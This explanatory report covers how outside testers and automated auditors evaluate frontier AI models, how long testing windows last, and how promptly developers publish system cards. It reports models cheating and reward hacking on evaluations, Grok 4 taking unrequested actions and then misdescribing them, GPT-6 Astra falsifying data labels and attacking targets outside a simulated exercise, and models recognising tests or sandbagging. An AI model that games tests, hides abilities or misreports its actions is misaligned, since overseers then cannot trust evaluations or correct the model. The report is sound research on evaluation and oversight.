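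The checks for cheating are necessary because a model may reach the goal in a way the testers didn't intend, which makes it look more capable than it is. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cybersecurity capability evaluations.

Running the same task six times often adds little information beyond the first run. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Repeated runs gave new information only about the remaining tasks. To measure a stronger model more precisely, testers mostly need new and harder tasks.

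Such tasks take a lot of work to make. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31. Timing one expert on a sixteen-hour task takes two working days, and METR can't use the attempt in its average if the expert fails. By February, METR (2026) considered even the larger collection nearly saturated, meaning the best models could solve almost every task in it.

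A saturated test can show that a model is better than the last one but not by how much. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's 95% confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It had also not published horizons for Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and said that its limited capacity sometimes forces it to skip a release.

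Longer tasks also need more tokens. In data from AISI and METR, the number of tokens an agent needs grows with human working time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

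Evaluators can save some of this effort by distributing their runs better. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that continues testing where a result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise enough.

### What automated auditors find

Developers increasingly use AI models to look for bad behaviour in other models. Anthropic's Petri, a free tool first released in October 2025, uses three models. An auditor receives a short description of a situation and acts it out with the target, the model under test, playing the user and inventing the files and tools. A judge then reads the record and scores it for problems such as deception or help with harmful requests. The first version came with 111 descriptions, and Anthropic tried it on 14 models. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on automated audits of coding agents, reports that similar agents had already helped test Claude Opus 4 before its release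 in 2025.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) extended the set to 181 situations. Two auditors each ran every situation once, producing 362 records per target, and three judges scored every record. In the audit, xAI's Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when questioned. Anthropic did not report how many problems the tool finds per hour or how it compares with human testers given the same amount of time. People still read the records with the most worrying scores. Reading all 362 would take one person about 90 hours at fifteen minutes each, so the scoring saves a lot of time if it picks out the right records.

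Petri tests many situations but makes only two attempts at each. If a model misbehaves in one out of ten runs of a situation, two independent attempts will miss the misbehavior 81% of the time. Anthropic cautions that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on the choice of situations. In a separate audit, Anthropic acknowledged that a model may look better than another only because the auditors didn't find the version of a situation that would have made the better-looking model misbehave.

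The information available to an auditor can change the result of an audit as much as the model does. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri on coding agents with four combinations of auditor and target, usually 20 times per condition. One of the behaviours they studied was reward hacking, in which an agent uses an unintended shortcut to get around an impossible coding task. Judges scored it from 1 to 10. In one combination, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor could look at a real software project for inspiration. In another, it rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor received records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. Most of that rise also appeared when the auditor saw only the summary of the benchmark's paper, which suggests it mainly needed a better idea of what to look for.

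Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on the other two behaviours, sycophancy and obedience to harmful instructions. They left out resistance to being shut down because it rarely occurred in their trial runs. Some runs testing obedience to harmful instructions failed because OpenAI's safeguards flagged requests from GPT-5.6, acting as the auditor, as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked them. The three judges agreed only moderately. A developer with a few days for an audit could therefore get a reassuring score from a poorly briefed auditor and have no time to try a second briefing.

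Researchers can check an auditor more strictly by giving it a problem with a known answer. *AuditBench* (2026) uses models with an implanted hidden behaviour. An auditing agent passes only if it identifies the core of that behaviour, and vague suspicions don't count. In at least one version of the test, the agent is told that there is something to find. Testers of a real model have no such assurance and must decide when to stop looking.

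Professional testers of AI products have similar doubts about automated auditors. Those interviewed for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) wanted to know whether the agent that invents the attacks was up to date, whether it had begun to repeat itself, and how reliably another agent detected failures. The study recommends that testers record which version of each auditing agent they used and evaluate the agents regularly. Otherwise, a change in the auditor between two releases could be mistaken for a change in the model.

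### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 98.9% of its test runs, about the share that OpenAI found for traditional tests, and a fault occurs once in every 1,000 runs that the model believes are real. Only about 132 of 12,000 test runs could then reveal the fault, and the chance of seeing it would fall from almost 100% to 12%. Doubling the number of runs would raise the chance only to 23%. The example is deliberately pessimistic, since a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works.

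Some of the clues that tell a model it is being tested come from careless construction, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool that returns inconsistent results. Others are inherent in the test, such as the confidential information that testers have to give a model to find out whether it would misuse it. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible steps, and revised the test situations by hand. Together, these changes produced a median reduction of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested.

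Most of the models still misbehaved about as often as before. The main exception was that several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's staff read the records and found that this was probably because the temptations were now so inconspicuous that some models overlooked them. A more realistic test can therefore produce a better score without the model being any safer. Research from Anthropic's fellowship programme also found that making tests more realistic doesn't necessarily change how often models misbehave. When the auditor could draw on real system instructions, tools and software projects, its records passed as real in 32.8% of comparisons with genuine ones, up from 4.6%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Slater and colleagues did find less reward hacking with a real software project, so the effect seems to depend on the set-up.

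Models could also use such awareness to hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI reported in December 2025 that models can sandbag when told to, but that it had not detected any doing so without instruction. Its detection methods became less accurate on a more complex task, partly because deliberate failure is hard to distinguish from a genuine mistake.

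Imitating real users more closely may not be enough to hide a test. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, another study from the fellowship programme, found that more natural opening messages did not make whole audits harder to tell from real use, because the harmful subject matter and the odd course of the conversations still revealed them as tests. An agent can also learn a good deal from the testing equipment. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform and took precautions to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

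## How many days outside testers have had

Developers decide when an outside tester gets a model and when the results are due. The time between those two dates is the testing window. Developers have published its length for only some models. Since 2024, the windows with exact figures have ranged from three days to about three weeks.

### The published record

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects testing times for models released between March 2023 and April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen checked parts of it, so individual entries may be wrong. The entries for three models match the original documents: OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and METR's report on the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table adds Claude Mythos 5.1, from Anthropic's system card, and GPT-6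 Astra, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The fifth column converts the testing times to working days, ignoring public holidays.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Published testing time | Working days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various experts | Not stated; recruiting began in August 2022 | Unknown | miclchen |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Various red-teamers | Early March until after launch; individual access not stated | Unknown | miclchen |
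| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | About 5 | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | 11 to 15 | OpenAI, miclchen |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, 10 July to 1 August | 17 | OpenAI, miclchen |
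| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | At most 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November | 9 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | miclchen |
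| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | METR | 10 working days | 10 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | At most 3 | OpenAI |

Testers of the same model often had different amounts of time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week for Opus 4.6, while AISI had three working days. METR had six days with o1-preview and twelve with o1-mini, the smaller model that OpenAI released alongside it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had given the testers of Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice".

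OpenAI said METR's evaluation of o3 lasted 15 days, while METR said it lasted three weeks. Both would be right if OpenAI was counting working days, but neither explained its figure. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR also called the time relatively short and said it had used only simple scaffolds, so more effort might have produced higher scores. METR said it worked on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks, although only ten days passed between its first access and its draft report.

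Other evaluations have no published length. METR (2026) listed what OpenAI provided for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, including the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, but did not give the number of days. OpenAI described AISI's alignment tests of Astra in detail without saying how long AISI had.

### METR's three weeks with GPT-5

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and delivered preliminary results 22 days later, on 1 August, according to miclchen. OpenAI released the model six days after that, on 7 August.

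METR wanted to know whether GPT-5 could make AI researchers more than ten times faster, sabotage its developer's work, or obtain money and computers and survive without human help. It began with its usual software tasks and estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks about two and a quarter hours long, compared with an hour and a half for o3. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from 65 minutes to four and a half hours.

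A model might also score badly on purpose, so METR used a program based on o4-mini to search the reasoning in 789 runs for signs of deliberate failure, and it found no clear evidence. When METR's staff read some of the records, they saw that GPT-5 sometimes considered whether it was being tested, and in one run it correctly named both METR and the task.

METR also asked OpenAI about what it couldn't test from outside. OpenAI answered, for example, that it had not trained GPT-5 to hide its reasoning and knew of no evidence that would contradict METR's main results. METR concluded that all three dangers were unlikely, and expected them to remain unlikely after a further improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5.

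Eleven months earlier, METR could not confidently set an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities. Small changes to the scaffold had raised the model's scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, but METR ran out of time after six days. The extra two weeks probably helped with GPT-5, but they were not the only difference. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, credited greater access and better evaluation methods, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. METR added in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

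Such answers can save an evaluator weeks of work, but only if they are true. When METR used a similar list of questions for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it said it had not verified OpenAI's replies and was assuming they were correct.

METR also pointed out that an alarming result for GPT-5 would have come too late, because the best time for precautions had passed before METR got access. The dangers it studied can arise before release, when a company's own staff use a model or someone steals it. Three more weeks just before the launch would not have solved this problem, but three weeks during training might have.

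### Apollo Research's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their users and developers. It received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and a second the following Monday. Anthropic released the model on Thursday, 5 February. That left at most eight full working days before launch, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that, according to miclchen.

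Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. It expected that developing the experiments would take "a significant amount of time", and Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment.

The model's ability to recognise tests may explain why Apollo needed new experiments. Anthropic's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports evidence that the model could often tell tests from real use even when it did not mention doing so. A low rate of deception in Apollo's existing tests would then have been hard to interpret. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo had already raised this concern about the low rates it measured in Sonnet 4.5.

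Seven months later, Apollo had even less time with GPT-6 Astra but did publish results. It tested a near-final version for three days and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the instructions explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, the true rate in that situation is below about one in 6,700, with 95% confidence.

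Apollo thus completed at least 30,000 runs in three days, but most of them repeated one task, and the evaluation covered only six test environments. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of samples contained a mention that it was being evaluated. Apollo warned that, because of this awareness and the limited time, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. More repetitions of the same tests would have added little evidence, and different, less recognisable tests might have taken weeks to build.

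Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6, so no one could mistake a hurried look for a clean result, but the public learned little about the model. Apollo's findings on Astra are informative about one kind of falsification, but readers who miss the warning could easily think they show more than they do.

### What a number of days leaves out

The model can change during the testing window. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on the 7th, which OpenAI declared final on the 11th. On the 12th, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this version and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR collected its main results after this warning and sent OpenAI a draft report on the 14th, so it had about two of the ten days to collect them.

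The length of a testing window also does not show how complete the testing was. For infrastructure reasons, METR could not run OpenAI's Codex program on exactly the same tasks as its own scaffold, and it examined only 81 records with visible reasoning. METR tested earlier checkpoints of GPT-4.5 and o3, and AISI received an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5.

The number of days is also a poor measure of how much work testers did. More than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, an average of twelve or thirteen hours each. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, assigned more than 70 of its own experts to the model for several weeks and used software to generate almost a million hostile conversations. Experts can find a lot in a few hours, as AISI did when it jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours.

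Usage limits also affect how much testers can learn. OpenAI restricted the rate at which Apollo could run GPT-5 with visible reasoning but gave it high-speed access to Astra. An evaluator that already had suitable tests could therefore learn more in three days of high-speed access than in a week of restricted access.

More time would not solve every testing problem. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in METR's tests than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. If METR counted the cheating as failure, as it usually does, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours. The estimate was more than 270 hours if METR counted the cheating as success, and 71 hours if it left out the affected runs. METR considered none of these figures reliable. Extra runs could have made each estimate more precise, but METR would still have had to decide how to treat the cheating.

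Developers need time to act on what testers find. Before GPT-5's release, two outside groups spent two weeks attacking the connections between ChatGPT and services such as email. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. OpenAI changed some safeguards before the launch and planned further work on the other risks.

With GPT-5.5, some testers had more time left over than others. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, finished on 9 April 2026, two weeks before OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI says outside red-teamers confirmed its repairs to the cybersecurity safeguards, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

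AISI's work on Astra was also unfinished at launch. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. After AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. When OpenAI published the system card, AISI was still investigating whether Astra attacked these targets only because it had recognised the simulation, which affects how worrying the result is.

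The developer's review of the evaluator's report may take up part of the schedule. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and said it had not changed its conclusions in response to the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR sent its Codex-Max draft on 14 November and published the report on 19 November.

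### The standard of 20 working days

Two documents from 2025 give a benchmark for these testing periods. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes a period of "at least 20 business days" as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for external evaluations, calls at least 20 business days "often necessary" for the various stages of testing "substantially novel systems". miclchen quotes both passages.

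The Code and AEF-1 both leave room for shorter tests. The word "most" allows exceptions to the Code's figure, and AEF-1 applies its figure to substantially new systems, not routine upgrades. Charnock and colleagues at one point describe the Code as requiring 20 days for most evaluations, which is stronger than the quoted wording. They also suggest that basic access with little background information might be enough for a minor update, although the developer has to judge correctly that the update is minor.

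No testing window of known length in the table reaches 20 working days. METR had 17 with GPT-5 before it delivered its preliminary results. If its access continued until the day before launch, the total was exactly 20, but miclchen found no public evidence either way. METR had half the recommended time with Mythos 5.1, and AISI had less than a sixth with Opus 4.6. A shorter window does not prove that a developer broke the Code, because the Code allows exceptions and some of the evaluations took place before it appeared in July 2025.

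Charnock and colleagues see some advantages in testing windows of one to three weeks, which fit launch schedules, take up less of the developer's staff time, and can provide some assurance that a model stays below dangerous levels of ability. Longer windows let evaluators build tests for the particular model and repeat them often enough for reliable statistics, but they require more supervision and may delay a release.

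Apollo's decision on Opus 4.6 supports the view that evaluators with short windows usually have to rely on existing tests, since Apollo cited the time that new experiments would take. AISI, however, created a new test for Astra after seeing models carry out similar attacks on real software projects. It may have started this work before it received the model, in which case the testing window understates its preparation time.

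The Frontier Model Forum estimates less than 20 working days, a couple of weeks at most, barring surprises. But even METR's standard evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so three working days is too short for it, let alone for new tests.

Giving every flagship the full period would also strain the evaluators. Twenty working days is 28 calendar days, and the seven developers in Segreto's count together released a flagship every eight days on average in 2026. An evaluator that tested all of them would be running three or four evaluations at any time. METR already skips some models because its capacity is limited. Longer windows would help most if evaluators also hired more staff or focused on the models that differ most from their predecessors.

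### Whether testers are getting less time

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. The longest testing periods in the public record are the oldest. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4, and red-teamers worked on GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch. But these periods cover whole testing campaigns, and OpenAI did not say how long any one person or organisation had access. Comparing them with METR's seven days on GPT-4.5 therefore exaggerates the decline.

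Comparing the time a single evaluator had with each model is fairer. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, seven with GPT-4.5, 15 to 21 with o3, and 22 with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its testing periods for OpenAI's models grew longer while the average gap between the company's flagship releases fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025. The next testing period, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was only ten days, but METR was mainly checking the narrower question of whether that model was a small step beyond GPT-5.

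METR's testing periods for Anthropic's models also show no sign of a steady decline. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week in early 2025 and had two weeks with Mythos 5.1 in 2026. AISI's published testing periods for Anthropic's models were all short: less than a week for Sonnet 4.5, eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6. The period for Opus 4.6 was the shortest, but three models in just over four months are too few to establish a trend.

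miclchen also left out models without a published testing time, and warns that the rest may not represent the whole industry. The list has only one entry for Google, whose outside testers had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", and none for Meta or xAI. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists ten evaluations that METR carried out in partnership with developers by the end of 2025, but miclchen found METR's testing time for only six of them.

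The missing figures could bias the record in either direction. Developers may prefer to publish long testing periods, while evaluators have a reason to mention short ones because they need to explain the limits of their results. Public evidence supports the claim that outside testers usually get far less than 20 working days, but it can't establish whether their time has shrunk as releases have accelerated. To settle that, developers would have to publish dated timelines for all their outside evaluations, like the one METR published for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

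## What developers publish about their tests, and when

Outsiders learn about a developer's safety tests mainly from its system cards. If a card appears on launch day, other researchers can look for gaps in the testing while customers are still deciding whether to use the model. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI all released major products without a system card.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

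| Product | Launch | First system card | Delay | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days | A card for the first paying users |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Mid-April | About three weeks | A card at launch, and detailed test results for longer |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | No card | A card of any kind, though OpenAI published some scores in May |
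| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | Six weeks | A card at launch |

Deep research is an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. According to OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, the company did more automated testing and more manual probing before it widened access. The first customers were therefore using the agent while OpenAI was still testing it for some risks. OpenAI had trained the agent to resist prompt injection, but those customers could not yet read about that danger in a system card.

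Google had promised the US government, and later an international summit in Seoul, that it would publish information about its models' abilities, limits and risks. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it and that a model card was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published one a week later. The first version of the card was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, called its safety information "meager", as Fortune reported. Google denied that it had broken its commitments.

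Google explained in the 9 May revision of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it writes one detailed technical report for each family of models, after general release. Customers can therefore use a preview for months before the full report appears. Google DeepMind's online list, *Model cards*, dates the latest version of this card 27 June, three months after the launch.

OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model and never published a model card for it. xAI published one for Grok 4 six weeks late, and customers now change models so quickly that many would have switched to another before the card appeared.

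None of these delays proves that a company skipped its tests. But outsiders could not check without a card, and they can tell from a late card when the tests took place only if the developer dates them.

### Releases in 2026

OpenAI has published its main cards more promptly since then. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) came out on 5 March, the day of the launch, and GPT-6 Astra's card also came out on launch day.

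The March card did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version that OpenAI released on the same day. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026) traced the same gap to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. Mahajan and the co-author discovered it by accident, after a Claude model running a biology benchmark for them used GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the ordinary version. The mistake cost them $6,000 and produced noticeably higher scores. When they looked for OpenAI's own safety results to compare, they found none for Pro.

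The two later corrected their article. Pro is probably the ordinary model using more computing power to produce several lines of reasoning and pick the best, and OpenAI had treated Pro versions this way since o3-pro in 2025. OpenAI argues that the ordinary model's results are a good guide to both. McFadyen and colleagues found that extra computing power improves some abilities much more than others, so how good a guide the results are depends on the danger. OpenAI made an exception for GPT-5, testing the Pro version separately on biology because the model was close to a biological threshold. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI set out the general rule in the card and tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computing power could change the risk. Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro could cause a catastrophe, mainly because of OpenAI's filters, but wanted published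 results to support that view.

Google's reports have also become longer and more punctual. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promises more information than earlier cards. Google also published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. The blog thezvi published a complaint that Google did not name its outside testers, who could otherwise have confirmed the basic facts.

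Google DeepMind's list gives only the date of each card's latest revision. For Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, that is the date of the launch, so both cards must have been available by then. The record for the Gemini 4 models is less complete:

| Model | Release | Card on Google's list on 23 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | Yes, dated 13 October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late October, to selected users | No |
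| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | No |

Argon had the fullest documentation. On 13 October, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. It also covers whether the model recognised tests or deliberately did badly in them.

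Google opened Neon to paying subscribers and software developers on launch day, according to Levytam (2026) in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis*. Five days later, Google's list of model cards still had no card for Neon or Carbon, although Google had described the list as comprehensive in Gemini 3 Pro's card. Google may have published the information elsewhere or considered Argon's report sufficient for the whole family.

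The 2026 evidence on xAI is more about what the company tests and discloses than when it publishes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised xAI for having no test results on automated AI research and found no procedure linking a dangerous result to the decision to release a model.

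OpenAI and Google have therefore improved their documentation most where it had been criticised, in the system and model cards for their main models. Documentation is weaker for variants and for successors released soon afterwards, which make up much of a fast release schedule.

### OpenAI's online hub and short addenda

In May 2025, OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page showing how its models perform on tests for harmful content, jailbreaks, false statements and conflicting instructions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* presented it as a response to criticism of the company's safety work. OpenAI said that system cards describe a model at launch, while the hub would let it report changes afterwards. The hub covered only part of what a system card contains and did not include tests of dangerous abilities.

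OpenAI now also publishes its system cards on a website called *Deployment safety*. On 24 November 2026, four of the eight latest entries were addenda or updates to earlier cards. One introduced GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. Others covered October revisions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

OpenAI had used shorter documents before. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for the two previous versions. *GPT-5.4 is a substantial upgrade*, a 2026 review, called the cards for such small upgrades "mostly duplicative". An addendum saves readers from searching a long document for the few results that have changed, but they have to rely on the developer's judgement that everything else has stayed the same. They also need to know which old results the developer measured again.

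An update can include substantial new testing. In August 2026, OpenAI reported how a revised GPT-5.6 performed on a test of difficult conversations based on real use. It had introduced the test because an older one had become relatively saturated. The company warned that the error rates were not typical of ordinary conversations, because it had chosen cases that its existing models handled badly.

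The website also makes corrections easier to follow. On 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI clarified which of the model's alignment tests it had built after training and added a warning that finding no failures does not prove the model reliable in other settings. A dated change log records both revisions. Google's list shows that a card has changed but not how. But people who decided to use Astra before these revisions did so without the fuller warning. Many would have read only the short safety overview, in which OpenAI called Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and referred readers to the card for details.

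### The STREAM reporting standard

A card can appear on time and still leave out what readers need to judge a test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (August 2025) proposed a standard for reporting automated question sets on chemical and biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

STREAM has 28 criteria, but no more than 23 normally apply to a single test because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automated ones. The criteria cover the danger the test is meant to detect, the questions and grading, the elicitation, the scores, the comparison with human experts, and the developer's interpretation. Each criterion has a minimum requirement for partial credit and further requirements for full credit. A developer can withhold sensitive details if it gives them to an independent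 body that vouches for them in the report.

One criterion in the standard covers how long a developer's safety teams had between the results and the launch to interpret the results and communicate their conclusions. A developer gets partial credit for giving some indication of this time, and full credit for giving a rough figure, such as a number of days or a range of dates. In the standard's invented example, the tests were complete by 23 December, the team discussed them from 1 to 15 January, and the company released the model on 25 January.

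This period is separate from the testing window, so a company could test a model for a month and then give its staff one afternoon to interpret the results. McCaslin and colleagues consider a few hours or days a sign of hurried risk management. But a company that truthfully reported one afternoon would still earn full credit, because STREAM grades the reporting and not the tests. The criterion would show readers how long the staff had, and readers would have to judge whether that was enough.

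Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025. Two of the researchers usually scored each test independently, then all three researchers settled disagreements and sent their findings to the companies for comment. For one test of o3, OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and for another 8 of 22. Anthropic's best result for Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 of 19.

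Across the three reports, at least one company partly met each of 16 criteria, and none met the other seven. No company gave an example question, described its elicitation fully, or specified what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Mowshowitz noticed the last of these omissions a year later in Anthropic's biological assessment of Mythos. Reed and colleagues do not single out the time criterion in their discussion, so their summary does not show how the companies did on it.

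A missing detail can change what a score appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a set of virology questions, which suggested no progress. But it had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google did not report how human experts performed on the tests it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro. Published figures show that the model beat experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest, though the humans took a harder version of one test.

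The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose three of the most open developers, so the results can't represent the whole industry or cards published in 2026. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

A much larger audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the basic problem persists. It examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, most of them outside safety. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. A developer's unconfirmed score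 may therefore be accurate for its own set-up but still mislead someone who uses the model differently.

### Transparency indexes and ratings of safety frameworks

Other audits grade whole companies. In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Anthropic's disclosure of its biological and chemical tests as highly detailed and Google's as moderately detailed, and found none from DeepSeek. In November, the institute noted that Anthropic had run its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, but had not tested it for chemical risks.

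The institute's summer 2026 index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the evidence available by 3 June, and the institute averaged their grades. Five of the companies answered the institute's questionnaire.

| Company | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 | Information sharing, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
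| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- overall, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Changes in grades since winter may not reflect better or worse testing, because the institute added indicators on military use and on companies' responses to serious incidents. The experts could also weigh the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute does not publish their individual grades. Its six indicators for risk assessment include human trials, elicitation and outside testing, but none specifically covers how long testing lasted.

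Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) looks at openness more broadly, including training data and computing power. Seven of its 13 companies submitted their own transparency reports, and the Stanford team prepared the other six, including Anthropic's. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the companies and criteria had changed. Anthropic did not submit a report but ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's index, which shows how much a ranking depends on its criteria.

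*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the safety commitments of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by making commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

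All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits. Stelling and colleagues found that many promises used phrases such as "may consider", so outsiders could hardly tell whether the companies had kept them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges by mid-2026 to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit.

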